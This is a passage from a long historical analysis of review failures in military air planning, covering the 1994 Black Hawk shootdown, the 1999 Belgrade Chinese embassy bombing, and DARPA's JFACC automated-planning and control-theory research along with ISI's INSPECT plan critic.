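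Snook attributed the missing handover on 14 April partly to a broken computer terminal, which hindered communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because crews normally skipped the handover even when both controllers were in their usual seats. If they are right, the habit of skipping it was the more important cause, and a working terminal would not have helped. Kometer (2005), in *Command in Air War*, a doctoral thesis by an Air Force officer, describes a similar danger in air operations generally, where people drift from procedures in slack periods and then fail to work as one system when their tasks suddenly depend closely on each other.

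The two explanations are compatible. The pilots broke a rule that might have saved the helicopters, although GAO thought it hard to predict whether contacting the command element would have changed the outcome. But the order should have shown the pilots who was there, and the AWACS crew should have told them. They would then not have needed to identify a helicopter from a fast-moving jet in a few seconds. An Air Combat Command official counted over 130 separate mistakes, so which one to call the cause is a matter of choice.

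### From a street address to the wrong building

In March 1999 NATO opened a 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. The Belgrade case began when officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nominated one target for bombing, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The officers had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in the district of New Belgrade, but not the coordinates a bomber needs.

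In July 1999, CIA director George Tenet explained to a House committee how an officer had obtained the target coordinates. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the officer used two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the Chinese embassy's location at the time, so the officer estimated the directorate's position with a technique soldiers learn for locating distant points on the ground.

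Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, gave the Chinese government a more detailed account on 17 June. The 1997 map clearly marked two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, and all three had known addresses. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and transferred the street numbers along them. This method works only if parallel streets have the same numbers in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, which was not the case in New Belgrade. The lines led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the directorate.

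The method gives an approximate location and was never suitable for aiming bombs. But once someone had turned the estimate into coordinates, the coordinates didn't show how rough it was. Tenet concluded that people who nominate targets in cities should state how confident they are in the location and what evidence they have for it.

### Reviews that compared a record with its copy

The nomination then passed several reviews, none of which could have found the mistake in the way the reviewers carried it out:

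| Review | What the reviewers examined | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The case for nominating the target | Nobody asked how the officer had located the building |
| European Command, coordinates | The target sheet, against a database entry by an analyst at the US mapping agency | The comparison was circular |
| European Command, risk to civilians | Maps, satellite images and records of protected sites | The records had the embassy at its old address, and the images showed no flags or seals |
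| The Pentagon | The same questions again | The reviewers had no new information about the location |

The error occurred partly because the CIA had little experience in nominating targets. It normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and did not assemble complete nominations on its own. The Independent reported that this was the only target the agency nominated during the campaign. The agency had no written procedure for the officers involved. Because the package contained no warning about the location, reviewers elsewhere assumed the location was accurate, and the identification, in Pickering's words, "took on the mantle of fact".

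The check against protected sites was supposed to catch this kind of mistake, and it would still have stopped the strike if the records had shown the embassy in the right place. The embassy had moved in 1996 from a site about four miles away in Old Belgrade, but several US databases still held the old address, including the "no-hit list" of buildings that aircraft should not attack. Pickering explained that the target and no-hit databases "were not independently constructed", so the outdated address had been copied from one to another. A reviewer who consulted several of them would have found that they agreed and could easily have taken this for confirmation.

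The Chinese embassy's correct address was not hard to find. It was in the telephone book and the diplomatic list, and American diplomats had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the right address, but nobody had entered it in a database. Some government employees knew where the embassy was, but none of the reviewers asked them. The reviewers had no reason to wonder about the Chinese embassy in particular, so they needed to ask a broader question, such as "Does anyone who knows this part of the city recognize this building?"

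### What happened to one officer's doubts

An intelligence officer who was not involved in the review did come close to finding the error. He learned of the nomination by chance and remembered information from a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. The CIA gave this account of his attempts to raise the matter:

- On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples, told him that the building seemed to be the wrong one, and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his view.
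- He did not manage to pass this on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. He did not yet know that the building was on the list of targets for attack.
- On the afternoon of Friday 7 May he returned and discovered that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the same officer in Naples. Another officer there told him that the aircraft was already on its way.

He then tried to explain his doubts to the second officer. People in Europe recalled him saying that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. At about midnight in Belgrade, the B-2 dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs, which hit the building the crew had aimed at.

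The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy, but a credible doubt about whether it was the directorate should have been enough to postpone the attack, since a fixed building could be struck later. He raised his doubts by telephone with colleagues at his own level, and they never reached a senior manager who might have stopped the strike. The procedure provided no way for someone outside the chain of review to object.

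His memory of earlier information about the building was also the only source in the process that did not depend on the faulty estimate or the outdated databases, so it could contradict the target sheet when the official checks could not.

### China's rejection of the American account

The day after the bombing, Cohen and Tenet (1999) called it an error in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. Pickering later admitted that some early American statements had been confused and contradictory. When he presented the American explanation in June, the Chinese government told him that it was unconvincing and that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

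Pickering had anticipated the claim that the bombing was deliberate. He argued that the United States had no motive, since the bombing damaged its relations with China and its diplomacy over Kosovo. He also denied that a small group of officials could have arranged it, because the errors arose in separate places and some dated from 1997. That argument has some force, since a conspirator in 1999 could not have planned on a clerical omission two years earlier. But it does not rule out that someone recognized the target as the embassy late in the process and said nothing. On that possibility, Pickering could only cite the investigators' statement that they had found no evidence of it.

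Both detailed accounts of the Belgrade bombing come from the government that dropped the bombs, so outsiders can do little to check them. If the bombing was deliberate, it shows little about how review fails. But the accounts contain a great deal that embarrassed the agencies concerned, and they agree on the main points. The mechanism they describe would also defeat repeated checking anywhere.

### Why more reviewers may not help

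Suppose that a target list contains 100 errors and that each reviewer misses 20% of them. If the reviewers work independently, the first leaves 20 errors and the second misses 20% of those, leaving 4. As a share of the original errors, this is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%. A third reviewer would reduce it to 0.8%.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors that one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the next reviewer to find. If the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors because the record used to check them is wrong, every later reviewer who relies on that record will miss the same 20.

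Real reviews probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine that 10 of the 100 errors match a wrong entry in the shared record, so that nobody who relies on it can find them. The other 90 are visible, and each reviewer overlooks one in nine of them through inattention. One reviewer still misses 20 errors in total, 10 for each reason. After *k* reviewers, the number remaining is

10 + 90 × (1/9)ᵏ.

| Reviewers | Errors left if all are independent | Errors left if 10 match a shared wrong record | Errors left if all the missed ones do |
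|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 10.0 | 20 |

In the middle case, almost all the benefit comes from the second reviewer, and further signatures mostly increase confidence. A commander who sees five approvals and assumes they are independent will expect about 3 errors in 10,000 to survive, but the true figure is 1,000 in 10,000. The Belgrade target had at least five reviews, counting the three CIA meetings, European Command and the Pentagon.

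Using a separate source therefore helps more than reading more carefully. In the middle case, a perfect second reviewer who used the same record would leave 10 errors, while one who missed 40% of errors but worked from an independent record would leave 8.

In the Black Hawk case, by contrast, the sources disagreed, but nobody had the job of comparing them. The F-16 squadron had a schedule that the F-15 squadron lacked, and the helicopters' transponders were sending a code that did not match the one for the zone. Comparing the sources would have exposed both problems.

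### Whether the length of the order mattered

The embassy entry was well formed but factually wrong. The Black Hawk error is harder to classify. The missing flight times were a fault visible within one entry, but they also hid a conflict between entries, because without them nobody could tell that the helicopters and the fighters would be in the same airspace.

Document length explains very little in either case. On a typical day, Provide Comfort flew 30 to 40 fighters, in groups of two or four, and various other aircraft. Even if the order had 60 entries, one person working at the pace assumed for the 1991 order could have read them all and compared all 1,770 pairs in about an hour. The accident board's legal adviser told GAO that the evidence showed the F-15 pilots had read both volumes of the longer companion document, the airspace control order, including the rule about reporting unidentified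 aircraft.

NATO's campaign in 1999 was far larger, with thousands of sorties against many hundreds of targets, but an order containing only this mission would have sent the bomber to the same building. The wrong coordinates dated from mid-April, about three weeks before the attack, and reviewers had considered this target separately several times.

The failures lay mostly in how the organizations divided work and passed on information, which a shorter order would not have changed. In northern Iraq, the Army and Air Force planned flights separately and no longer had the post that connected them. In Washington, an agency nominated a target without rules for doing so, and military reviewers accepted the location it gave without checking it. In both cases, some people had the missing facts, but no procedure led anyone to ask them.

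These two cases don't show how much harm long orders do in general, because investigators studied them on account of their serious consequences. If an error deep in a long order sent a tanker to the wrong place, it would waste fuel and perhaps force the cancellation of an attack, but Congress would not hold a hearing about it.

Volume did matter in another way, through the workload of the people behind the order. Leveson and colleagues describe AWACS crews strained by shrinking budgets and more frequent deployments. The crew on duty over Iraq had trained together only briefly, and 14 April was its first day working as a team. The Air Force later increased the number of crews from 28 to 40. In the Belgrade case, Tenet refused to blame a shortage of staff or time, but he acknowledged that the agencies had neglected their databases for years in favor of current operations. He thought it impossible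 to keep records up to date for every city in the world, and analysts gave priority to military targets over places nobody intended to attack. After the bombing, US agencies began requiring reports whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved, and they planned to ask other governments to help locate their own buildings.

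## DARPA's JFACC program: automated planners, then control theory

TBMCS assembled missions that people had chosen. In the late 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried to automate the choice. It named the program JFACC, after the Joint Force Air Component Commander. Until the end of 1998 the program relied on artificial intelligence planning software. DARPA then stopped that work and asked specialists in control theory to treat a military operation as something a controller could steer, much as an autopilot steers an aircraft. In both phases "automated" meant that software would choose missions, or at least propose them.

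### From "air superiority" to one attack

SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework for the first phase. The project's final report, *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000), describes a system for "living plans" that would change as the war did. The system used software called SIPE-2 to write the plans. SRI had already tried SIPE-2 on military problems, and *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes a prototype that used it to develop courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff offers a commander.

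SIPE-2 uses hierarchical task network planning. The software starts with a goal that nobody can carry out directly and repeatedly breaks it into smaller goals until it has only actions that somebody can perform. It does this using a library of rules called operators, which people write in advance. Each operator specifies the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies, and the subgoals that achieve it. If no operator fits a goal, the software goes back and tries another way of achieving a higher-level goal.

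SRI demonstrated the method on a fictional war over an island called Cyberland. One branch of the plan ran roughly as follows:

| Step | Goals | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attain air superiority on the first day | The user sets this goal |
| 2 | Gain defensive air superiority; gain offensive air superiority | Both are necessary |
| 3 | Defend against all threats; breach the enemy's air defenses; extend air superiority from the breach | The attack opens a gap first and widens it later |
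| 4 | Breach the defenses in the Sentani sector | The place and width of the gap |
| 5 | Deny the enemy its picture of the air over Sentani | Blinding the defenses comes before destroying them |
| 6 | Attack a particular early-warning radar | The target and the means of attack |

The first three steps follow the demonstration exactly, and the rest condense many more steps. Reading the table from the bottom up shows the reason for the mission. Attacking the radar is meant to blind the defenses, which would open the gap and so help gain air superiority. The plan therefore kept the strategies-to-tasks reasoning that a finished order mostly lacks, so a reviewer could find out what any attack was for.

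The full plans were far too long to read in this way. They had several thousand nodes (goals, conditions and actions) on as many as 25 levels, and SIPE-2 could produce one in less than a minute. The Cyberland plan, with about 2,200 nodes, would have taken one person about as long to read as a large air tasking order.

No one could compare all the plans the software might have written, either. SRI's planning operators included three widths for the gap in the enemy's defenses and, under one defensive strategy, four ways to protect each threatened site. With ten such sites, these choices alone give 3 × 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than three million, so a commander who chose between two finished courses of action would have seen almost none of the possible plans.

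### How advice, monitors and repair worked together

SRI let users restrict the search before it began. A module called the Advisable Planner accepted instructions in a limited form of English. Users could tell it, for example, to breach the defenses at Sentani or to use one type of fighter for all patrols over airfields. They could then click on a node to see which advice had influenced it.

Users could also change their advice after seeing a plan. In the demonstration, the user replaced a purely defensive scheme against enemy bombers with attacks on their runways, and SIPE-2 revised the plan. An earlier version of the module had regenerated the whole plan after every change, so users could lose the parts they liked. The newer version changed as little as possible. This matters for review because an officer who has approved one part of a plan does not want to recheck it whenever somebody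 changes another.

The demonstration then turned to an aircraft carrier, the *Kennedy*. One operator created a defensive task for each friendly site worth protecting. The software's data contained no threat to the carrier, so SIPE-2 marked the carrier's task as achieved without assigning any aircraft. It also created a monitor, a rule that links an event to a response. When the demonstrator typed in a report that antiship missiles had reached an air base within range of the carrier, the monitor requested a repair. About a minute later the plan included a fighter patrol to protect the ship.

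The software generated that monitor automatically. It went back through the steps it had used to build the plan and collected the conditions behind each choice of operator. It discarded conditions that could not change, such as geography, and those that earlier actions in the plan would bring about. It kept the remaining conditions only if SRI had specified a response to them, which might be to alert the user, repair the plan or start a standard procedure.

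The result was a list of assumptions that had to remain true, which could be more useful to a reviewer than the plan itself. But the list contained only conditions that someone had thought to put into an operator. The filter for unchanging facts was also risky, because it would probably have removed a building's location, which was the fact that was wrong in Belgrade in 1999.

The software repaired a plan by removing everything beneath the affected goal and planning that part again. If this failed, it moved up to the parent goal and tried again. Crews could continue to fly the rest of the plan.

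SRI's operating instructions for the demonstration include no step for a person to approve the carrier's new patrol. The framework loaded the repaired plan automatically. It did consult the user when the demonstrator reported a larger problem, the failure of the breach at Sentani. The user could then ignore the failure, leave the repair to the software or give advice. In the script, the user advised the software to open a second gap.

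A person could also declare a failure that the software had not detected. Myers gives the example of a commander who judges that a breach has failed even though every mission in it succeeded. The model may be too crude, or the commander may want more certainty before sending crews through the gap. The commander could then mark the goal and have SIPE-2 replan it without first finding the faulty entry.

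### What the planning knowledge and the tests left out

SRI had deliberately left detailed resource requirements out of the planning knowledge. An earlier system had combined the same knowledge with a separate scheduler, which checked whether enough aircraft were available. Without the scheduler, SIPE-2 could produce a well-reasoned plan that needed more aircraft than the force had. SRI wanted to add rough resource estimates as a "sanity check", but the project ended first. The software therefore chose targets and mission types but not which available aircraft would fly the missions, a large part of what an air tasking order decides.

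The software was slow to plan longer campaigns. It planned each phase of a war completely before beginning the next, and a phase could have 10 to 35 levels. Deeper plans took significantly longer, and Myers acknowledges that large ones became impractical. The figure of less than a minute applied only to plans for air superiority.

Nobody measured whether the plans were good. SRI built what Myers calls a "zero-fidelity" simulator, which had no model of how an attack works. The user set how often actions succeeded, failed or produced no report. SRI planned to use the simulator to compare repair methods by how quickly they worked and how many later failures they prevented, but it never ran those experiments. In the demonstrations, a person typed in each crisis from a script.

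Myers describes the repaired plans as provably correct, meaning that a simulated run would reach the original goals. This holds only if the operators and data describe the world correctly, and Myers concedes in the same report that they may not. The software could also handle only one failure at a time, so a second had to wait.

SRI spent four or five days changing most of the data when it moved its system from an earlier scenario in the western United States and Mexico to Cyberland. The operators needed no changes, although SRI had written them for a large land mass and Cyberland was a small island. The strategies may have been general, or they may have been too coarse for the difference to matter, but nobody could tell which without an evaluation.

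SRI's plans lost many of the reasons behind them when they left its system. Other teams in the program shared a database called the Plan Server, and SRI wrote a translator to put its plans there. The shared format had no good place for the operator behind a decision, the advice that had influenced it or the alternatives, so the translator omitted them. The format also stored complex items as plain text, which people could read but programs could not interpret. SRI therefore couldn't pass its plans through the shared format to INSPECT, a plan critic whose later version appears in *JFACC and Loom*, a short web page by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Storing each plan also took nearly 15 minutes, so the team had to load them before the demonstration.

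SRI had scheduled its main work on user guidance for the third year, but the project ended before then. It had planned to let commanders control the planning process as well as the resulting plan. A commander could have asked for three ways to breach the defenses, each with a different tradeoff between risk and resources, or told the software to wait for new intelligence before planning one sector. The existing advice module came largely from another DARPA-funded project.

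### Why planners wanted control over each element

Many planners did not want software to write the whole plan, even if it accepted their advice. Russ and Valente, in *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, report that military planners felt they needed control over each element of a plan and wanted to understand in detail why each objective led to its particular sub-objectives. They name SIPE as an example of the software that made these planners wary. Russ and Valente do not say how many planners they consulted, and they were developing an alternative at ISI. The concern is still reasonable, because an officer who has to defend a mission needs a better reason for it than that the software selected it.

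Their alternative, the Strategy Development Assistant, worked on one objective at a time. A planner selected an objective and asked for help, and the software offered one or more ways to divide it. It displayed the assumptions behind each recommendation under the proposed sub-objective. In one example, it recommended defending friendly sea lanes because the enemy could damage them, but did not recommend a separate defense against attack by sea because the enemy had no naval forces in range.

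A planner who disagreed could correct the assumption or overrule the recommendation. Correcting the assumption was more useful because the software then recalculated its other recommendations and recorded what the planner believed. If later reports contradicted that belief, the software could prompt the planner to reconsider. If the planner overruled a recommendation, the software kept it on the screen beside the planner's choice so a colleague could see where the two differed.

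Another reason Russ and Valente left final decisions to people was that they did not expect their software always to be right. But a planner who spent one minute on each of 2,000 objectives would need more than 33 hours, nearly half of the 72 hours in a short planning cycle. They therefore suggested that in an emergency a planner might let the assistant fill in several levels, and then change the plan only at the end. That would save time but leave the planner with a long finished plan to check.

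### The end of the first program

DARPA ended the effort in December 1998, about 20 months into SRI's three-year contract. Colonel Daniel McCorry, who managed the later program, and Stephen Morse, its chief technologist, explained the decision in 2000 in *Bringing Control Theory to C2* ("C2" means command and control). They said it had quickly become clear that other military programs were pursuing similar work on planning and scheduling. DARPA's role was to support more radical research, so the program needed a new idea.

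SRI also described practical difficulties, but did not present them as the reason for the closure. Almost from the start, DARPA redirected the project toward a large demonstration, and travel, documentation and integration took up much of the time intended for research. The demonstration focused on producing a single plan, while SRI was mainly interested in how plans should change afterward. Only weeks before the demonstration, the organizers expanded it to include changing the plan during execution, and DARPA provided no simulated war in which to test such changes.

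Neither account claims that the automated planner produced bad plans, and without an evaluation there was little evidence either way. The closure therefore shows that DARPA no longer considered the approach distinctive enough to fund, but it is weak evidence about whether software could choose missions well. McCorry also had an interest in presenting the successor as a clean break, although he had visited SRI to see the old system only a month or so before it lost its funding.

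### A controller tested against a simulated battle

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting it. McCorry and Morse used the F-16 as their analogy. The aircraft is too unstable for human reflexes to control, so a computer makes constant small corrections while the pilot decides where to go. They hoped a commander could similarly direct an operation while software handled the corrections.

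Each research team connected a controller to a "plant", a term from the chemical industry for the process under control. Here the plant was a simulated battle with weapons, targets, sensors and enemy forces. The controller sent commands to the simulation, which advanced the battle and returned reports that the controller used to choose its next commands. A separate contractor supplied the official version of each simulation and made sure that no other information passed between it and the controller. Because the controller also had its own internal model of the battle, the researchers had to model everything twice, once in the simulation and once in the controller.

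This design let the teams test what happens when the controller's model is wrong. DARPA told them to start with scenarios that suited their methods, then vary the conditions until the controller failed, for example by removing data or making the enemy act unexpectedly. But the teams could also specify how their simulated battle should behave, so success in the first kind of test meant only that a method worked when the simulation matched its assumptions. McCorry and Morse admitted that many of the models were still crude.

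### Model predictive control and the cost of changing a plan

One of the main approaches was model predictive control. The controller estimates the current situation, predicts the results of different plans over a certain period, and picks the best. It carries out only the first part of that plan, then re-estimates the situation and calculates again. Unlike ordinary replanning, the calculation accounts for the information that will arrive later. It may therefore leave two aircraft unassigned until the afternoon's photographs come in, if waiting is likely to be worth more than attacking immediately.

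Frequent recalculation has an obvious disadvantage. Squadrons, tanker crews and controllers are already working from the published plan, and a better plan may not be worth the disruption. In 1991 one day's order had required 231 changes. McCorry and Morse proposed including the amount of change in the calculation. A simple version would choose the plan *p* with the highest value of

V(*p*) − λ × D(*p*, *p*₀).

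Here V is the expected military value of the plan, *p*₀ is the published plan, D is how much the two plans differ, and λ is the penalty for each unit of change. Suppose the published plan is worth 100 points. Plan A is worth 104 but changes 12 missions, and plan B is worth 103 and changes two.

| Penalty λ per changed mission | Published plan | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 103.4 | 102.9 | A |
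| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | 102 | B |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 99 | Published plan |

The person who sets λ decides among the three plans without looking at individual missions. In 1991 staff officers had to make this judgment separately for each change, often in a hurry, and a common penalty would at least be consistent. But if the penalty is based on the number of missions changed, retiming a tanker counts the same as retiming a fighter, although the tanker may affect a dozen other flights. McCorry and Morse suggested measuring the effect on logistics instead.

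### A commander who sets the odds

Honeywell Laboratories, one of the contractors, applied the idea to single tasks such as destroying a group of missile sites. Jelinek (2002), in *Model Predictive Risk Control of Military Operations*, explains that a senior commander would specify a deadline, the probability of success and the acceptable losses. The software would then calculate the smallest force that met these terms, and recalculate after each mission.

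In Jelinek's example, the commander wants 11 missile sites destroyed within 36 hours with a 95% probability of success, and the enemy also has one decoy. Each round trip takes six hours, so there is time for six missions. With assumed lethality values of 0.2 for the missile sites and 0.9 for the attacking aircraft, the software recommends sending seven aircraft first and continuing with the survivors. It predicts the loss of slightly fewer than three aircraft.

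In one simulated battle that went well, the software withdrew three surviving aircraft after the first mission and one more after the second. In another, the first mission lost more aircraft than expected, and the software requested two more. Of 100 simulated battles, 99 succeeded and one missed the deadline.

Jelinek then ran the test with the user entering 0.1 for the lethality of the enemy missiles, although the true value in the simulation was still 0.2. This time 93 battles succeeded, six ran out of time and one ended in defeat. By Jelinek's calculation, about 17 would have failed without the corrections between missions. The corrections prevented more than half of those failures but did not reveal that the entry was wrong.

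The method left much of the work to the staff. In another example, no number of bombers could keep losses to five unless the lethality of the enemy fighters was first reduced from 0.5 to about 0.38. The software could calculate that figure, but an officer had to decide whether to achieve it with escorts, jamming or a night attack. Honeywell also had not yet addressed scheduling. Its software could recommend how many aircraft to send on the second mission but could not schedule the mission for a time when a tanker and the airspace were free, so nobody could have issued the result as an air tasking order.

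### From reading plans to watching deviations

A commander using such a system would see much less detail than the staff did in 1991. Several teams worked on condensing information as it moved up the chain of command. Individual aircraft positions would normally stay at the lowest level and would go higher only if something significant had gone wrong. McCorry and Morse reported that one team had reduced the data by a factor of 10 to 100.

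Summaries of this kind could show things that a complete plan does not. One team simulated an enemy advance with different shares of friendly aircraft assigned to attacking air defenses. Results improved sharply as the share passed about 30%, then only slightly as it rose further. From this curve, a commander could see that the share should stay above about 30% and that the exact figure beyond that mattered little.

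Condensing data also removes information, and McCorry and Morse warned that different levels might have inconsistent pictures of the same battle. A rough estimate could appear to be an established fact by the time it reached the top level, as happened with the Belgrade coordinates.

The controllers could also act as a warning system. They predicted how a battle should develop, so software could subtract the prediction from observers' reports and alert the commander when the difference grew too large. McCorry and Morse thought this might be worthwhile even if nobody ever allowed a controller to run an operation. *The DARPA JFACC program* (Heise and Morse, 2000) lists prediction and tracking among the possible uses of the research, alongside fully autonomous operation.

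This is review by exception, with flags triggered by the results of the battle. A mistaken model is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the number in the earlier lethality error is the chance that one shot destroys an aircraft, the model predicts one loss after ten shots, while the true average is two. But two or more losses would occur about 26% of the time even if the model were right. After 100 shots, the model predicts 10 losses with a standard deviation of 3, while the true average is 20. That difference is a clear warning, but by then the force has lost about ten more aircraft than planned.

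A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones. If 1% of normal missions triggered an alert, a day with 2,000 normal missions would produce about 20 false alerts. McCorry and Morse wanted alerts for deviations that were large and consistently in one direction, which would reduce false alarms but require more observations.

Some errors cause no deviation from the prediction. A system that compared predictions with results would have recorded the Belgrade bombing as a success. Watching for deviations can reveal that the enemy is stronger than expected or that attacks are failing, but it can't replace checking the target before the attack.

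### Who decides what a target is worth

The first obstacle McCorry and Morse named was that many of the controllers needed an objective function, a formula that scores each possible result. It usually subtracted the value of the aircraft lost from the value of the targets destroyed. The researchers assumed that these values existed, but in a real headquarters somebody would have to supply them, a task McCorry and Morse called "notoriously difficult and counter-intuitive".

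A small example shows how much can depend on one number. HERON 21 can attack the fuel depot, worth 10 points, or a bridge, worth 14. Either attack has an 80% chance of success. The planners estimate an average loss of 0.1 aircraft at the depot and 0.3 at the better-defended bridge.

| Value of one aircraft | Score for the depot | Score for the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 − 2 = 6.0 | 11.2 − 6 = 5.2 | Depot |
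| 15 | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | 11.2 − 4.5 = 6.7 | Bridge |

The choice changes when the value of an aircraft falls below 16. Few officers could explain why it should be 15 and not 20, yet the number would affect every mission in the plan. A reviewer who read the finished order would see a sensible attack on a bridge and have no reason to suspect that it depended on a doubtful number. Reviewing the values would be much quicker than reading the order, but a mistake in a value would do more damage than a mistake in one entry of the order.

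Jelinek argued that a bomber's military value comes from what else it could do, not from its purchase price, so it differs between the first day of a war and the last. Jelinek considered it unfair to ask field commanders how many bombers a particular enemy air base is worth, because they can't know. Senior commanders should make that judgment and pass down only the task, with its deadline, probability of success and acceptable loss.

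These terms are more natural for an officer, but they involve the same judgment. An officer who accepts the loss of five bombers for a bridge is putting a value on the bridge. The probabilities can also mislead. If an operation depends on ten independent tasks, each with a 95% chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time.

Other teams tried to avoid numerical values. One asked the commander only for a desired end state and calculated how likely each course of action was to reach it. Another developed "ordinal games", in which the commander ranks possible outcomes without scoring them. Ranking is easier than scoring, but it may not determine which action to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a commander who prefers destroying two targets to destroying one, and one to none, could still choose either the certain destruction of one target or an even chance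 of destroying both.

Some controllers also needed information about what the enemy valued. Several teams treated the battle as a game in which the enemy wanted the exact opposite of what the friendly side did. This assumption leads to cautious plans, but real enemies may have other aims. One team tried to infer the enemy's preferences from its actions, and considered provoking a reaction to get more data.

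McCorry and Morse named two further obstacles. Someone would have to build a new model for each conflict, often quickly, and the controllers would need reliable battlefield reports despite the enemy's attempts at deception. The program's engineers also looked for ways connected controllers might disturb one another. For example, two controllers could wait indefinitely for each other's decisions or repeatedly overshoot a target in opposite directions.

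### How the program ended and what survived

The control-theory program finished in fiscal year 2001. It received $20.9 million in fiscal year 2000 and $7.0 million in 2001 for final experiments, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001). In the same document, DARPA concluded that the work had demonstrated the value of control theory for military command. The 2002 edition states that the last experiments connected the new methods to air operations systems "via simulation", so the evidence for DARPA's conclusion came from simulated battles.

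Neither document names a headquarters that adopted a JFACC controller, although DARPA reported such successes for other projects in the same budget. Special Operations Command, for example, was already using early versions of Active Templates, a planning tool modeled on a spreadsheet. DARPA credited it with making one kind of planning four times as fast and cutting the number of people who tracked a battle to one-sixth.

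The research continued in other forms, while air operations centers went on choosing their missions by hand. SRI supplied parts of its framework to DARPA projects on managing reconnaissance and coordinating small ground units. The control theorists' work led to a program called Man and Machine Command and Control, which cost about $10.5 million in 2001. In April of that year, DARPA's *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA)* (2001) invited proposals on a closely related problem, coordinating teams of semi-autonomous vehicles so that one person could control five or more unmanned aircraft. The contact was Sharon Heise, who had described the JFACC program with Morse.

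## INSPECT and other programs that searched plans for errors

Air Force planners were wary of software that wrote plans, such as SIPE-2, but some welcomed software that criticized the plans they had written. Such programs, called plan critics, search a finished or partial plan for faults and report them to a person. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California built one called INSPECT in the mid-1990s with officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group at the Pentagon. INSPECT only searched for faults in plans that people had written, and did not choose missions or assemble an order.

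INSPECT checked campaign plans rather than air tasking orders. A campaign plan is a hierarchy of objectives for the whole campaign. In the form Russ and Valente describe, planners divide each objective into smaller ones until each belongs to one aircraft flying one mission. INSPECT worked on the upper levels, which contain purposes and few details. It could not have found two flights booked on the tanker MULE 11 at the same minute, because planners have not assigned tankers at that stage.

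### What strategies-to-tasks gave a program to check

Planners had traditionally listed possible targets, picked some of them and assigned aircraft. They did not have to write down how each target would help the campaign, and sometimes an attack hindered it. In *INSPECT*, Valente, Gil and Swartout give the example of a bridge that aircraft destroy early in a campaign, although friendly forces could have used it later.

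The strategies-to-tasks method, still new to the Air Force when ISI began its work, helps planners avoid such mistakes by tying each task to a higher objective. One chain of objectives runs as follows:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| National goal | Maintain survival |
| National security objective | Deter or defeat aggression |
| National military objective | Deter or defeat large-scale regional aggression |
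| Campaign objective | Attain air superiority |
| Operational objective | Suppress the enemy's ability to launch sorties |
| Operational task | Destroy key hardened support facilities at air bases |

A list of targets does not show which attacks lack a purpose. If the plan is a hierarchy that places each target under an objective, a program can use no military knowledge and still detect an attack with no objective above it. However, a planner can pass this check by choosing a target first, such as a depot, and then writing an objective to justify it.

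### A restricted grammar for objectives

The Checkmate officers wrote their plans in an editor called the Air Campaign Planning Tool. They could link objectives and set their order in time, but the objectives were ordinary sentences, such as "Gain air superiority in the western region". The editor stored each sentence as a string of characters without interpreting it.

That was enough to find an objective with no parent, but not to compare the meanings of two objectives. "Destroy fuel depots in the west" and "Eliminate western petroleum storage" mean nearly the same thing but share no important word. "Protect fuel depots in the west" differs from the first objective by a single word but means the opposite.

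ISI judged that interpreting free English would be a research problem in its own right, and the planners refused to write in a very different style. The two sides settled on a case grammar, in which each objective consists of a verb and a few slots that the verb allows. This was practical because the planners used fewer than 30 verbs. "Destroy", for example, nearly always took a physical object such as missile launch sites. An objective could also include restrictions:

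| Slot | Example |
|---|---|
| Verb | Destroy |
| Object | Petroleum distribution facilities |
| Area | In the Western Region |
| Time | Before the 15th day of the campaign |
| Resources | Using B-52s from a particular base |

With objectives in this form, a program can work out that destroying radars in the Western Region is a narrower aim than destroying them everywhere. The editor offered valid ways to complete each phrase as the planner typed. Planners could still enter free text, but INSPECT could then check little more than the links around that objective.

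The grammar was useful even without the program. While helping to write it, the officers ruled out "Conduct operations", a common objective in their plans, because the phrase describes everything in an air campaign. According to Valente and colleagues, the grammar also made explicit for the first time what counted as a reasonable objective.

### Why the planners chose consistency checking

Before building anything, ISI offered the Checkmate officers six tasks that a program might perform:

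| Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Rank targets by priority | The planners doubted that anyone could state the rules |
| Estimate early on whether the plan is feasible | ISI added a rough version later |
| Find inconsistencies that creep in during editing | The planners chose this |
| Check the plan against the rules of engagement | The planners saw that the necessary information was not readily available online |
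| Check the plan against military doctrine | The planners expected a quagmire |
| List missing objectives | ISI added this later |

The researchers had expected the officers to want help with ranking targets, since ranking is so central to an air campaign. Interviews many months later showed that the officers had been right to avoid it, because a target's priority comes from the objective it serves. A program therefore has to know the priorities of the objectives before it can rank the targets.

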